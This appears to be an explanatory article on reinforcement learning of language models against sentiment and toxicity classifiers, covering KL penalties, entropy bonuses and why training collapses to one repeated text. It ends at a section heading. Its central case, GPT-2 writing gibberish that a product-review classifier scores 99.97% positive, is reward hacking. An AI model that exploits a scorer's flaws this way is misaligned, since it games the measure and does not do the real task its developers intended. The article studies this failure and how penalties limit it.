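# Reinforcement learning against sentiment and toxicity classifiers, and the degenerate text it produces

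## Language models, text classifiers and reward

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to its probability. A text classifier takes a finished text and returns a number, such as the estimated probability that a film review is favourable or that a comment is abusive. Researchers can combine the two through reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts and receives a numerical reward for each. The language model writes text, the classifier's score serves as the reward, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely.

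Training a language model on a classifier's score is attractive because nobody has to write examples of cheerful or polite text by hand. The score replaces a reader's opinion. But a sentiment classifier only estimates sentiment, so a text can score well without being grammatical or relevant to the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on the score alone, and it wrote gibberish that the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Understanding that result requires some background on language models and classifiers, and on what a figure like 99.97% means.

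### How GPT-2 assigns probabilities to text

OpenAI's experiment used GPT-2, a language model the company announced in February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word from all the previous ones, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. More precisely, it predicts the next token, a string of characters common enough to have its own entry in the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and four model sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Given up to 1,024 tokens of text, GPT-2 assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

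From these next-token probabilities follows a probability for any whole text, by multiplication:

$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Here ρ is the language model and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt is "The film was", and GPT-2 gives "really" a probability of 0.10, then "good" 0.20, then a full stop 0.30. The continuation "really good." has probability 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006. Researchers mostly work with the natural logarithm, here about −5.1, because the logarithms of the factors add up and the raw probability of even a short paragraph is very small.

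To continue a prompt, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, computes new probabilities for the longer text and draws again. The same prompt therefore gives different continuations on different tries. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 when they had GPT-2 continue passages from novels.

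GPT-2 has faults even before it is trained with a reward. OpenAI listed repetitive text among its failures, along with sudden changes of topic and descriptions of impossible events, such as fires burning under water. A repeated phrase in the output of a reward-trained model is therefore not necessarily caused by the reward. A fair comparison is with the output of the same model before that training.

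### From labelled examples to a score

A text classifier is trained on labeled texts. The IMDB dataset, a standard one, contains 50,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative. The network takes a review and returns a raw number, which a fixed formula converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the correct label. The trained network returns a number for any string of tokens, including strings unlike any real review.

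Ziegler and colleagues built their sentiment classifier this way from Amazon product reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. As the reward they took the raw number, which is the log odds that the review is positive. If p is the probability and s the log odds, then

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the log odds are about +2.2. Log odds of +8.0 mean odds of roughly 2,981 to 1, or a probability of 99.97%. Even odds give log odds of 0, and a text that the classifier rates as probably negative has log odds below 0.

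Using log odds instead of probability as the reward changes which improvements training favours. Probability cannot exceed 100%, but log odds have no upper limit. Going from 99% to 99.97% adds less than one percentage point, but it adds about 3.5 to the log odds, about as much as going from 50% to 97%. With log odds, making a very favourable text even more favourable can therefore increase the reward about as much as making a neutral text favourable.

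Some classifiers return two raw numbers, one per label, and the difference between them is the log odds. In Hugging Face's tutorial *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, the classifier returned 2.56 for positive and −2.29 for negative on "this movie was really good!!", which gives log odds of 4.85, or a 99.2% probability of being positive. For "this movie was really bad!!" it returned −2.73 for positive and 2.34 for negative, which gives a 0.6% probability of being positive. The tutorial uses only the raw positive number as the reward, which differs from the log odds but also has no built-in upper limit.

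Toxicity classifiers work on the same principle with messier labels. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the discussion. People disagree about which comments fit this definition, so the training labels are fractions. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten crowd workers judged each comment, and a comment that six out of ten called toxic received the label 0.6. Jigsaw has published datasets of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which 5,000 crowd workers rated, and about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017.

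Researchers disagree about how literally to take the resulting score. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) treats it as an estimate of the probability that a reader would find the comment toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a collection that is half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real discussion, and that a score corresponds neither to the severity of a comment nor to the agreement among raters. Their scepticism seems justified, since participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) disagreed with Perspective's verdict half the time even on comments that it scored at 0.9 or higher. Researchers will have little chance to investigate further, because Jigsaw is ending the service on December 31, 2026, according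 to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

The same caution applies to a score of "99.97% positive", which a classifier computes with a formula that was never fitted to gibberish. The score does not mean that 9,997 out of 10,000 readers would call the text positive.

### One round of training

The Hugging Face tutorial is a convenient small case, because its code shows every step. One round goes like this:

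1. The program takes the opening of a real film review from the IMDB dataset, two to seven tokens long, as the prompt.
2. GPT-2 continues the prompt by four to fifteen tokens, drawn at random as described above.
3. The classifier takes the prompt and the continuation together and returns its raw number for "positive". This number is the score.
4. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) changes GPT-2's parameters a little, so that continuations with high scores become more likely and those with low scores less likely.

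The model learns in step 4. For example, if the prompt is "The film was", two rounds might produce "dull and far too long", with a score of −2.0, and "a joy from start to finish", with a score of +2.5. PPO compares each score with a running estimate of the score such a prompt usually gets, say +0.3. The second continuation beats the estimate by 2.2, so the update raises the probability of each of its tokens in that position. The first falls short by 2.3, so the update lowers the probabilities of its tokens. PPO also limits the size of each update. With the tutorial's settings, once an update has changed a token's probability by about 20%, changing it further brings no gain.

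The tutorial generates about 20,000 continuations in batches of 256 prompts, which takes around two hours on one GPU. On a sample of 16 prompts, the average score rose from 0.16 before training to 1.69 after it, and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. The sample is tiny, but training almost certainly raised the scores.

Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, which logs a similar run, contrasts this method with ordinary supervised training, where the model receives the right answers instead of a single number. The number scores the continuation as a whole, and GPT-2 gets no example of a better sentence and no information about which words affected the score.

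### Policy, reference model and KL divergence

The language model in training is the policy, written π. It starts out as an exact copy of the reference model ρ, which stays frozen as a record of how the model wrote before. The scorer r is whatever supplies the number, a sentiment classifier in the example above. If the score is all that counts, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

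$$J(\pi) = \sum_{x} D(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The formula gives the average score over prompts x, drawn with probability D(x), and the continuations y that the policy generates for them. It does not include the reference model. Grammar and relevance to the prompt count only to the extent that the scorer's output depends on them.

How far the policy has moved away from the reference model is a separate measurement, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

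$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

For each text the policy writes, we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model and take the logarithm. We then average these logarithms over many texts. The average is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

In the simplest case, a continuation is a single word, "good" or "bad", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives "good" 0.9 and "bad" 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16, about 0.37 nats. A policy that always wrote "good" would have a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum here because the reference model already writes each word half the time. The divergence grows large only when the policy often produces texts that the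 reference model would almost never produce. If the policy always answers a prompt with one phrase that had a one-in-a-million chance before training, the divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

Real texts have too many possible continuations to sum over, so training programs estimate the divergence from texts the policy has just written, by comparing the log probabilities that the two models assign to the same tokens. The tutorial loads GPT-2 twice for this purpose. Ziegler and colleagues held their policy at a divergence of 10 nats when humans judged the sentiment. At that divergence, the policy's texts are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over a continuation of 24 tokens. Holding a policy at such a distance requires the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward in proportion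 to the divergence.

### Classifiers and reward models

In many later experiments, and in some of OpenAI's from 2019, the scorer is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons between texts. It has the same role in training as a classifier, and people often use the terms loosely, but a reward model's score means something different from a classifier's.

Ziegler and colleagues showed a person one prompt with four continuations and asked for the best one. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10 and given them up, because equally good labelers used the scale differently and the scores drifted as the model's writing changed. The reward model itself began as a copy of the language model with a new final layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same conversion as the common practice: a small added layer turns the network's last internal state into a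 single number. Training then raises the number for the text that the person chose relative to the numbers for the others. With two texts, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The same formula converts log odds to a probability here, but it uses the difference between two scores instead of the classifier's single score. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the difference in rewards as the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If two texts score 2 and 0, people are predicted to choose the first 88% of the time, and the prediction is the same for scores of 102 and 100. Because only the difference matters, the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues set it by convention, rescaling the reward model so that the reference model's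 texts had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of +8.0 from their sentiment classifier means that the classifier gives the text a 99.97% probability of being positive. The same score from their reward model would mean that the text scored eight standard deviations above the average for GPT-2's normal output, and it could not be converted to a probability on its own.

The classifier and the reward model also differ in where their training examples come from, which probably matters more in practice. The classifier learned from reviews that Amazon customers wrote to rate products, years before the reviews were used to steer GPT-2. The prompts in OpenAI's experiment came from novels, and the reward model learned from comparisons between continuations written by the model about to be trained. Researchers can also keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. In some runs, Ziegler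 and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training, using samples that included the policy's latest writing, while the product-review classifier stayed the same.

A reward model only approximates human judgement. It is a network trained on a limited number of noisy human comparisons, 5,000 in the main sentiment run. When two of OpenAI's hired labelers saw the same four continuations, they picked the same one as the most positive 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

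## Why training on the score alone ends in one repeated text

Training a language model on the score alone pushes it toward repeating one text for each prompt, even if the scorer is perfect. The training aims to raise J(π), the average score of the texts the policy writes. Moving probability from one text to a higher-scoring one always raises this average, so for any given prompt it is highest when the best-scoring text has all the probability.

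In a made-up example, a sentiment classifier scores three possible continuations 0, 4 and 8. The scores are log odds, so they correspond to probabilities of 50%, 98.2% and 99.97% that the text is positive.

| Continuation | Probability under the reference model ρ | Score r |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.9 | 0 |
| Positive text | 0.1 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 10⁻³⁰ | 8 |

The reference model's average score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A policy that always wrote the positive text would average 4, and one that always wrote gibberish would average 8. A policy that wrote each half the time would average 6, which is 2 points lower than writing only gibberish. The figure 10⁻³⁰ does not affect these three policies' averages, because J(π) contains only the scores and the policy's own probabilities.

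In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this outcome distribution collapse and argue that two popular explanations for it are insufficient. Poor exploration cannot be the whole cause, because a program that tried every possible text would still put all the probability on the best one. A faulty scorer cannot be the whole cause either, because even a text that deserved its top score should not be the only thing a language model ever writes. They concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may need only the best output. If several texts tie for the top score, every mixture of them is equally good under J(π), so the objective does not reward variety among them.

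By this argument, the policy ends up with one text per prompt. It ends up with the same text for all prompts only if that text scores best for every prompt. This is plausible when the classifier responds mainly to certain words, but much less plausible when the score depends on whether the continuation fits the prompt.

### How sampling decides which text

A training program cannot look up the best-scoring text, because there are far too many to list. It has to work with whatever the policy happens to write. The classic method is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It relies on an identity that Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, write essentially like this:

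$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and ∇ for the gradient, the direction of change in θ that raises a quantity fastest. The left side is the direction that raises the average score fastest. The right side is an average over texts the policy writes, so a program can estimate it from a batch of samples. The two sides are equal because the average score is the sum of π(y|x) r(x,y) over all texts, only π depends on θ, and ∇π equals π ∇log π.

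Each update raises the log probability of a sampled text in proportion to its score. Programs first subtract a number called a baseline from the score; PPO, for example, subtracts a running estimate of the usual score. The baseline does not bias the gradient estimate, because probabilities sum to 1 and ∇log π therefore averages to zero.

In the example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number per text and converts the three numbers to probabilities with a softmax, the standard formula for that purpose. The average push on each text is then its probability times the gap between its score and the average score:

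- neutral text: 0.9 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.36
- positive text: 0.1 × (4 − 0.4) = +0.36
- gibberish: 10⁻³⁰ × (8 − 0.4) = 7.6 × 10⁻³⁰

Training barely raises the probability of the highest-scoring text, because the policy almost never writes it. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million sampled continuations. In that many samples from the reference model, the gibberish would appear 2 × 10⁻²⁴ times on average. REINFORCE would settle on the positive text, which scores 4, and would almost certainly never sample the gibberish, which scores 8.

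Real policies do reach gibberish, probably because they do not have to find it in a single draw. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ over 24 tokens is about 1 in 18 per token, which is not rare. If the policy writes an ordinary sentence with one superfluous "wonderful" and the score beats the baseline, "wonderful" becomes more likely in that position, and in others too, since the same parameters produce every token after every prompt. Some sentences in later batches then contain the word twice. Each change to what the policy writes is small, and nothing in J(π) stops the changes when the sentences no longer make sense.

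Which text the policy settles on depends heavily on what it already writes, as Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) showed with a simulation in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. The simulation started with next-token probabilities from a translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. It gave a reward of 2 for one target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start and 0 for the rest. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps of REINFORCE, so the policy almost always chose the same token, usually the wrong one. The target became the most probable token within those steps only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps.

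Choshen and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for every token, which contains no information. A single update still lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85, because it raises the probability of each sampled token, and most sampled tokens were already likely. In a real German–English system, entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 while BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. Choshen and colleagues suspected that such gains came from this concentration of probability on fewer tokens. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes this, because it found that gains in BLEU did not track the concentration. However, it also found that every variant of the training generally made the output more concentrated, which is the finding relevant to collapse.

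Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to the probability factor in the push. If two texts score equally well but the policy writes one 2% of the time and the other 1%, the first gets twice the push and its lead grows. In their test on a grid with several equally good peaks, a relative of PPO concentrated on one of them, even with an entropy bonus. They call this collapse inevitable, which seems too strong. If all texts scored the same, every score would equal the average, and under their own equation the probabilities would not change. The gap between two equally good texts grows only while the policy still writes worse ones. The probability factor still explains why training settles on one text when several would give the same J(π).

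Training can also settle on a clearly worse text. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied a choice between two options with rewards of 1 and 0, using natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes to rarely chosen options. With a baseline of −1, even the worthless option counted as better than expected, so choosing it made it more likely. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs ended on the worthless option. This is less of a worry for plain REINFORCE, which they proved converges to the better option. In a similar three-option test, every run also reached the best option when the baseline was the expected score, which is roughly what PPO uses.

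### A price for leaving the reference model

Ziegler and colleagues changed the reward itself. For each text the policy writes, they subtracted a KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Averaged over the policy's texts, the deduction is β times the KL divergence, so each nat of divergence lowers the average reward by β points. A policy that always wrote gibberish would have a divergence of log 10³⁰, or 69.1 nats. At β = 1, its average reward would be 8 − 69.1 = −61.1. A policy that always wrote the positive text would have a divergence of 2.3 nats and an average reward of 1.7.

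The best policy under this reward is a mixture, and its exact form follows from a rearrangement. For a fixed prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log π\* − β log ρ + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the average of R cancels the terms in ρ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

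The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues stated this formula without deriving it, and Korbak and colleagues gave essentially the proof above.

At β = 1 the three texts have weights of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46 and 10⁻³⁰ × e⁸ = 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Dividing by their sum gives the positive text about 86% and the neutral text about 14%. R is then 1.85 for each of the three texts. The positive text scores 4 but loses 2.15 to the penalty, while the neutral text scores 0 and gains 1.85 because the policy now writes it less often than the reference model did. Since R is equal for every text, no text beats the average and the updates cancel out. The penalty preserves variety because it lowers a text's R as the policy repeats that text more often.

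The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Neutral | Positive | Gibberish | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 14% | practically 0 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 14% | 86% | practically 0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | practically 0 | nearly 100% | practically 0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.06 | practically 0 | 53% | 47% | 5.9 | 33 |
| 0.05 | practically 0 | 0.0002% | 99.9998% | 8.0 | 69 |

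When β drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the policy goes from almost always producing positive text to almost always producing gibberish. Gibberish scores 4 points more than the positive text, but its penalty is 66.8 nats larger before it is multiplied by β. Gibberish therefore earns the higher total reward when 4 exceeds 66.8β, which is when β falls below a threshold just under 0.06.

That threshold applies only to these numbers. The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, and a β that works with one scorer can be far too small for another. Log odds are also unbounded, so for any fixed β, a high enough score would outweigh the improbability of any text. This happens in practice when the scorer gives such a score to a text that the policy can reach.

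*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same formula as a guarantee against collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every text that the reference model could produce. The guarantee is true but nearly worthless in practice, since at β = 0.05 the positive text would appear only about once in 550,000 samples. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also finds that the optimum tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak.

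Training may also stop short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this with their product-review classifier. Because they had the scorer itself, they could estimate π\* by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, their policies scored well below the optimum at the same divergence, although longer training closed most of the gap. The check works only at small divergences, because at larger ones the texts that dominate π\* are too rare under the reference model to appear in any sample of practical size.

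### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the reference model as the prior, e^(r/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. Training with the KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, which finds the closest approximation to a posterior that is too complicated to compute directly.

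When the score is log odds and β is 1, the factor e^r is the classifier's odds that the text is positive. The prior odds of the positive text against the neutral text are 1 to 9. The evidence multiplies these odds by e⁴, about 55, so the posterior odds are about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

A small β gives the classifier's score too much weight. Since e^(r/β) is e^r raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.05 is equivalent to counting the score twenty times, as if twenty independent classifiers had agreed. Counted once, the score favours gibberish over the positive text by a factor of 55, which is far too little to overcome prior odds of 10²⁹ to 1 against it. Seventeen counts are enough. But they all come from one network, so if it is wrong about gibberish, the same error is counted every time.

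Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that language models degenerate when trained to maximise reward without a divergence term, while methods that match a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning, so the matching must be what works. This is a reasonable argument about which half of the objective keeps the text fluent. It does not make the reward reliable as evidence, and they acknowledge that a policy can exploit a reward model's errors. They also acknowledge that their account helps little in choosing β and does not explain why the average reward in one large set of experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

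### Why rewarding variety is not enough

If collapse is the problem, a more direct remedy would be to pay for variety. An entropy bonus adds α H(π) to the average score, where H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π over the policy's texts. Entropy is zero for a policy that always writes the same thing and highest for one that writes every possible text equally often. The best policy becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

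This is the earlier formula with ρ removed, and it follows from the same derivation if the reference model gives every string the same probability. In the example at α = 1, the weights are 1 for the neutral text, e⁴ ≈ 55 for the positive text and e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for gibberish, so their probabilities are about 0.03%, 1.8% and 98%. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the probability of gibberish was less than one part in 10²⁷. The difference comes entirely from the low probability that the reference model assigns to gibberish, which an entropy bonus leaves out.

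The problem is worse than the three-text example suggests. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10¹¹³ possible strings of 24 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. Under an entropy bonus at α = 1, a text with a score of 8 weighs as much as 2,981 random strings with a score of 0, but there are so many of them that the policy would write a different meaningless string every time. α would have to fall below about 0.03 for a single text with a score of 8 to outweigh 10¹¹³ strings with a score of 0, and the policy would then be close to repeating that one text.

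Practitioners report much the same dilemma in recent models trained on other tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found no stable setting for a fixed entropy bonus. The output collapsed when the bonus was too small and became incoherent when it was too large. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training with a simple entropy bonus left the probabilities for the first token nearly uniform, with meaningless tokens among the top-ranked ones. *TRE* (2026) points to the size of the vocabulary, about 150,000 tokens, of which only a few make sense at any point. Even a small chance of choosing one of the others adds up over a long text. If the chance is 1% at each token, a text of 24 tokens avoids senseless tokens entirely 79% of the time, but one of 512 tokens does so only 0.6% of the time.

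The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, as becomes clear when we split the logarithm:

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} = \beta\log\rho(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The term with ρ rewards text that has high probability under the reference model, and the term with π rewards variety. With only the ρ term and β = 1, the totals are −0.1 for the neutral text, 1.7 for the positive text and −61.1 for gibberish, so the best policy writes the same fluent, positive text every time. With only the π term, the policy's text is varied but not fluent.

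### From melodies to GPT-2

OpenAI took the penalty from earlier work on music and conversation. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues started with a network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They then trained it with rewards for following rules of composition, while penalising its divergence from a frozen copy. They took the idea of maximising reward while staying close to a prior policy from KL control, a branch of control theory that they credit to Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik. Jaques, Gu and colleagues contributed the use of a trained sequence model as the prior.

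For comparison, another network was trained on the rewards alone. Its notes had an average probability of about 0.026, or 1 in 38, under the frozen copy of the original network. Random choices from the 38 possible notes and other actions would have the same average. The versions trained with the frozen copy kept more of what the original network had learned, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's.

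The experiment also shows that whether reinforcement learning produces repetitive output depends on the reward. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. The reward included a penalty of 100 points for such repetition, and training brought the figure down to almost zero. But when Jaques and colleagues applied the same method to molecules, which chemists can write as strings of letters, the network learned to earn reward by writing "N" repeatedly or a long row of C's. They responded by adding penalties for strings that were too short or had too many consecutive carbon atoms.

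*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) then applied KL control to chatbots. The chatbots earned rewards for cheerful replies from users, longer conversations and asking questions, among other things. Without the KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it used plausible sentences that were more polite and cheerful than before. People who talked to the chatbots still gave the penalised versions mediocre ratings, about 14 to 14.7 in total on five seven-point scales, but these were clearly better than the 11 to 12 for the same kind of training without a penalty.

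Ziegler and colleagues cite both projects as the source of their penalty, which they combined with PPO and a much larger language model. They list three purposes for it: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the scorer is valid, and it is part of the definition of the sentiment task. They asked their labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, so without it no part of the reward would directly favor text that makes sense.

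### Holding the divergence at a target

Choosing β in advance turned out to be awkward. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made it hard to compare them. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the divergence they wanted and let the program adjust β during training:

$$e = \min\left(0.2,\ \max\left(-0.2,\ \frac{K}{K_0}-1\right)\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = (1+0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}$$

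Here K is the policy's current divergence and K₀ is the target. The first formula gives the relative error, capped at 20% in either direction, and the second changes β by a tenth of that percentage. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the 50% error is capped at 20% and β rises by 2%. If the policy is at 9, β falls by 1%. Each adjustment is at most 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 of them. The targets were 10 nats for sentiment judged by humans, 6 for vividly descriptive writing, and 8 for a small GPT-2 trained against the product-review classifier.

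A target divergence makes runs comparable, but it also pushes the policy to diverge by the full target amount. In the three-text example, always writing the positive text takes only 2.3 nats. With a target of 10 nats, a controller would therefore keep reducing β until, at about 0.062, the policy wrote gibberish 12% of the time. Real language has many texts between those extremes, so a real policy can diverge by 10 nats in better ways. But the divergence is an average, so even a moderate value can include occasional texts that the reference model would practically never write.

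## GPT-2 trained on a product-review sentiment classifier

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train GPT-2 on human judgements, but they first tested their method with a reward they could compute. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its scores in place of human judgements, which is why they called the task "mock sentiment". They included the 99.97% gibberish, a side result of this experiment, in an appendix to show what happens without the KL penalty.

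### The simulated judge

The mock sentiment classifier is a transformer like GPT-2, but much smaller. It has six layers with a width of 512, while the GPT-2 in the main experiments has 36 layers with a width of 1,280. By the usual estimate of 12 times the squared width per layer, the classifier's layers have about 19 million parameters and GPT-2's have about 708 million.

Before any reinforcement learning, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to predict the text of BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and this version became the reference model. In each attempt, the policy received a passage of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus and added 24 tokens. The classifier scored the passage and the continuation together, so the policy wrote only 27% to 43% of the scored text. A full training run had 2 million attempts in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, with four updates per batch.

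The experiment measured how many comparisons the method needs. The simulated person always chose the continuation with the higher classifier score. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices, trained the policy on the reward model, and tracked how the classifier scored the policy's text. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy scored nearly as well as one trained on the classifier directly. These results come from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, over five random seeds. They are weak evidence of how many choices real people would have to make, because the simulated person is perfectly consistent and real labelers often disagree.

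### One string for every prompt

Without the penalty, the policy gave the same continuation in every sample that Ziegler and colleagues printed:

> ! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily easily!

All six sample continuations, two for each of three prompts, are identical, including the exclamation marks. The prompts have little in common. In one, a woman thinks about a man who has given her a great deal. In another, a character named Palmer rolls her eyes at someone's clothes, and in the third, a speaker wonders whether a man might have escaped an exploding aircraft.

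The classifier's score may depend so little on the prompt that the same string scores highest for every prompt, or training may have settled on a string that scored well for every prompt and never found a better one for each. Six samples cannot distinguish these explanations, or even prove that the policy always wrote this string. If they are random draws, a policy that wrote it only 61% of the time would still produce it six times in a row about once in 20 tries.

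Ziegler and colleagues then trained a policy with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. They aimed for an entropy of 30 nats, equivalent to choosing among 10¹³ equally likely texts. The table below has one of the two samples for each prompt, next to what GPT-2 wrote before reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | GPT-2 before reinforcement learning | Trained with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The generous man | "had no idea how to release that gift, but she knew" | "' equally particularlyprisinglyprisingly Liam Liam! Love this ride instantly" |
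| Palmer | "corset and corset and a blasted corset. If" | "initially relativelyprisingly instantlyprisingly Liam Liam! Love this ride instantly" |
| The aircraft | "simply didn't hear me coming or he was just coming out" | "instantly initially overwhelmingly Chloe! Love this ride instantly instantly instantly tightly" |

The fragment "prisingly" is the end of "surprisingly" and is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. All six samples are different, but each contains "! Love this ride instantly", so most of the variety is in the first half. None of the samples relate to the prompts. GPT-2 also repeated itself before it received any reward, as the corsets in the middle column show, but that repetition was more relevant to the prompt because Palmer might have been looking at corsets.

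Both policies had an average score of around +8.0. The bonus therefore made the output more varied with almost no loss in score, so the string with the four "easily"s is only one of many that score about this high. If the policy with the bonus reached its entropy target, the classifier gives roughly the same score to something like 10¹³ other strings after each prompt. The matching averages also suggest that +8.0 is close to the highest score this classifier gives to anything GPT-2 can learn to write. Log odds have no upper limit, but a particular network may never produce a much larger number.

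The printed continuations are only about 12 tokens long, and the prompts have about two dozen tokens, fewer than the stated minimum of 32, so these samples probably come from a shorter version of the task. The length matters little for the conclusion, but it changes how much variety 30 nats represents. Spread over 12 tokens, 30 nats is equivalent to about 12 equally likely choices per token, compared with only three or four over 24 tokens.

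The result may not generalise fully, because it comes from one classifier and a 2019 language model, and Ziegler and colleagues report no repeat runs without the penalty. Another random seed might have produced different words, however much the classifier influenced them. The drift away from sensible text is less likely to be an accident, because two differently trained policies both ended up producing gibberish with the same score. A larger language model would not change the objective, since the best policy for the score alone depends only on the scorer.

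The outcome can differ with another scorer, however. In a run without the penalty (β = 0) in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the divergence from the reference model rises and then wanders, which the lecture describes as a healthy shape. Leaving out the penalty is dangerous when nonsense gets the highest scores, as it evidently does with the mock sentiment classifier.

### What each nat of divergence buys

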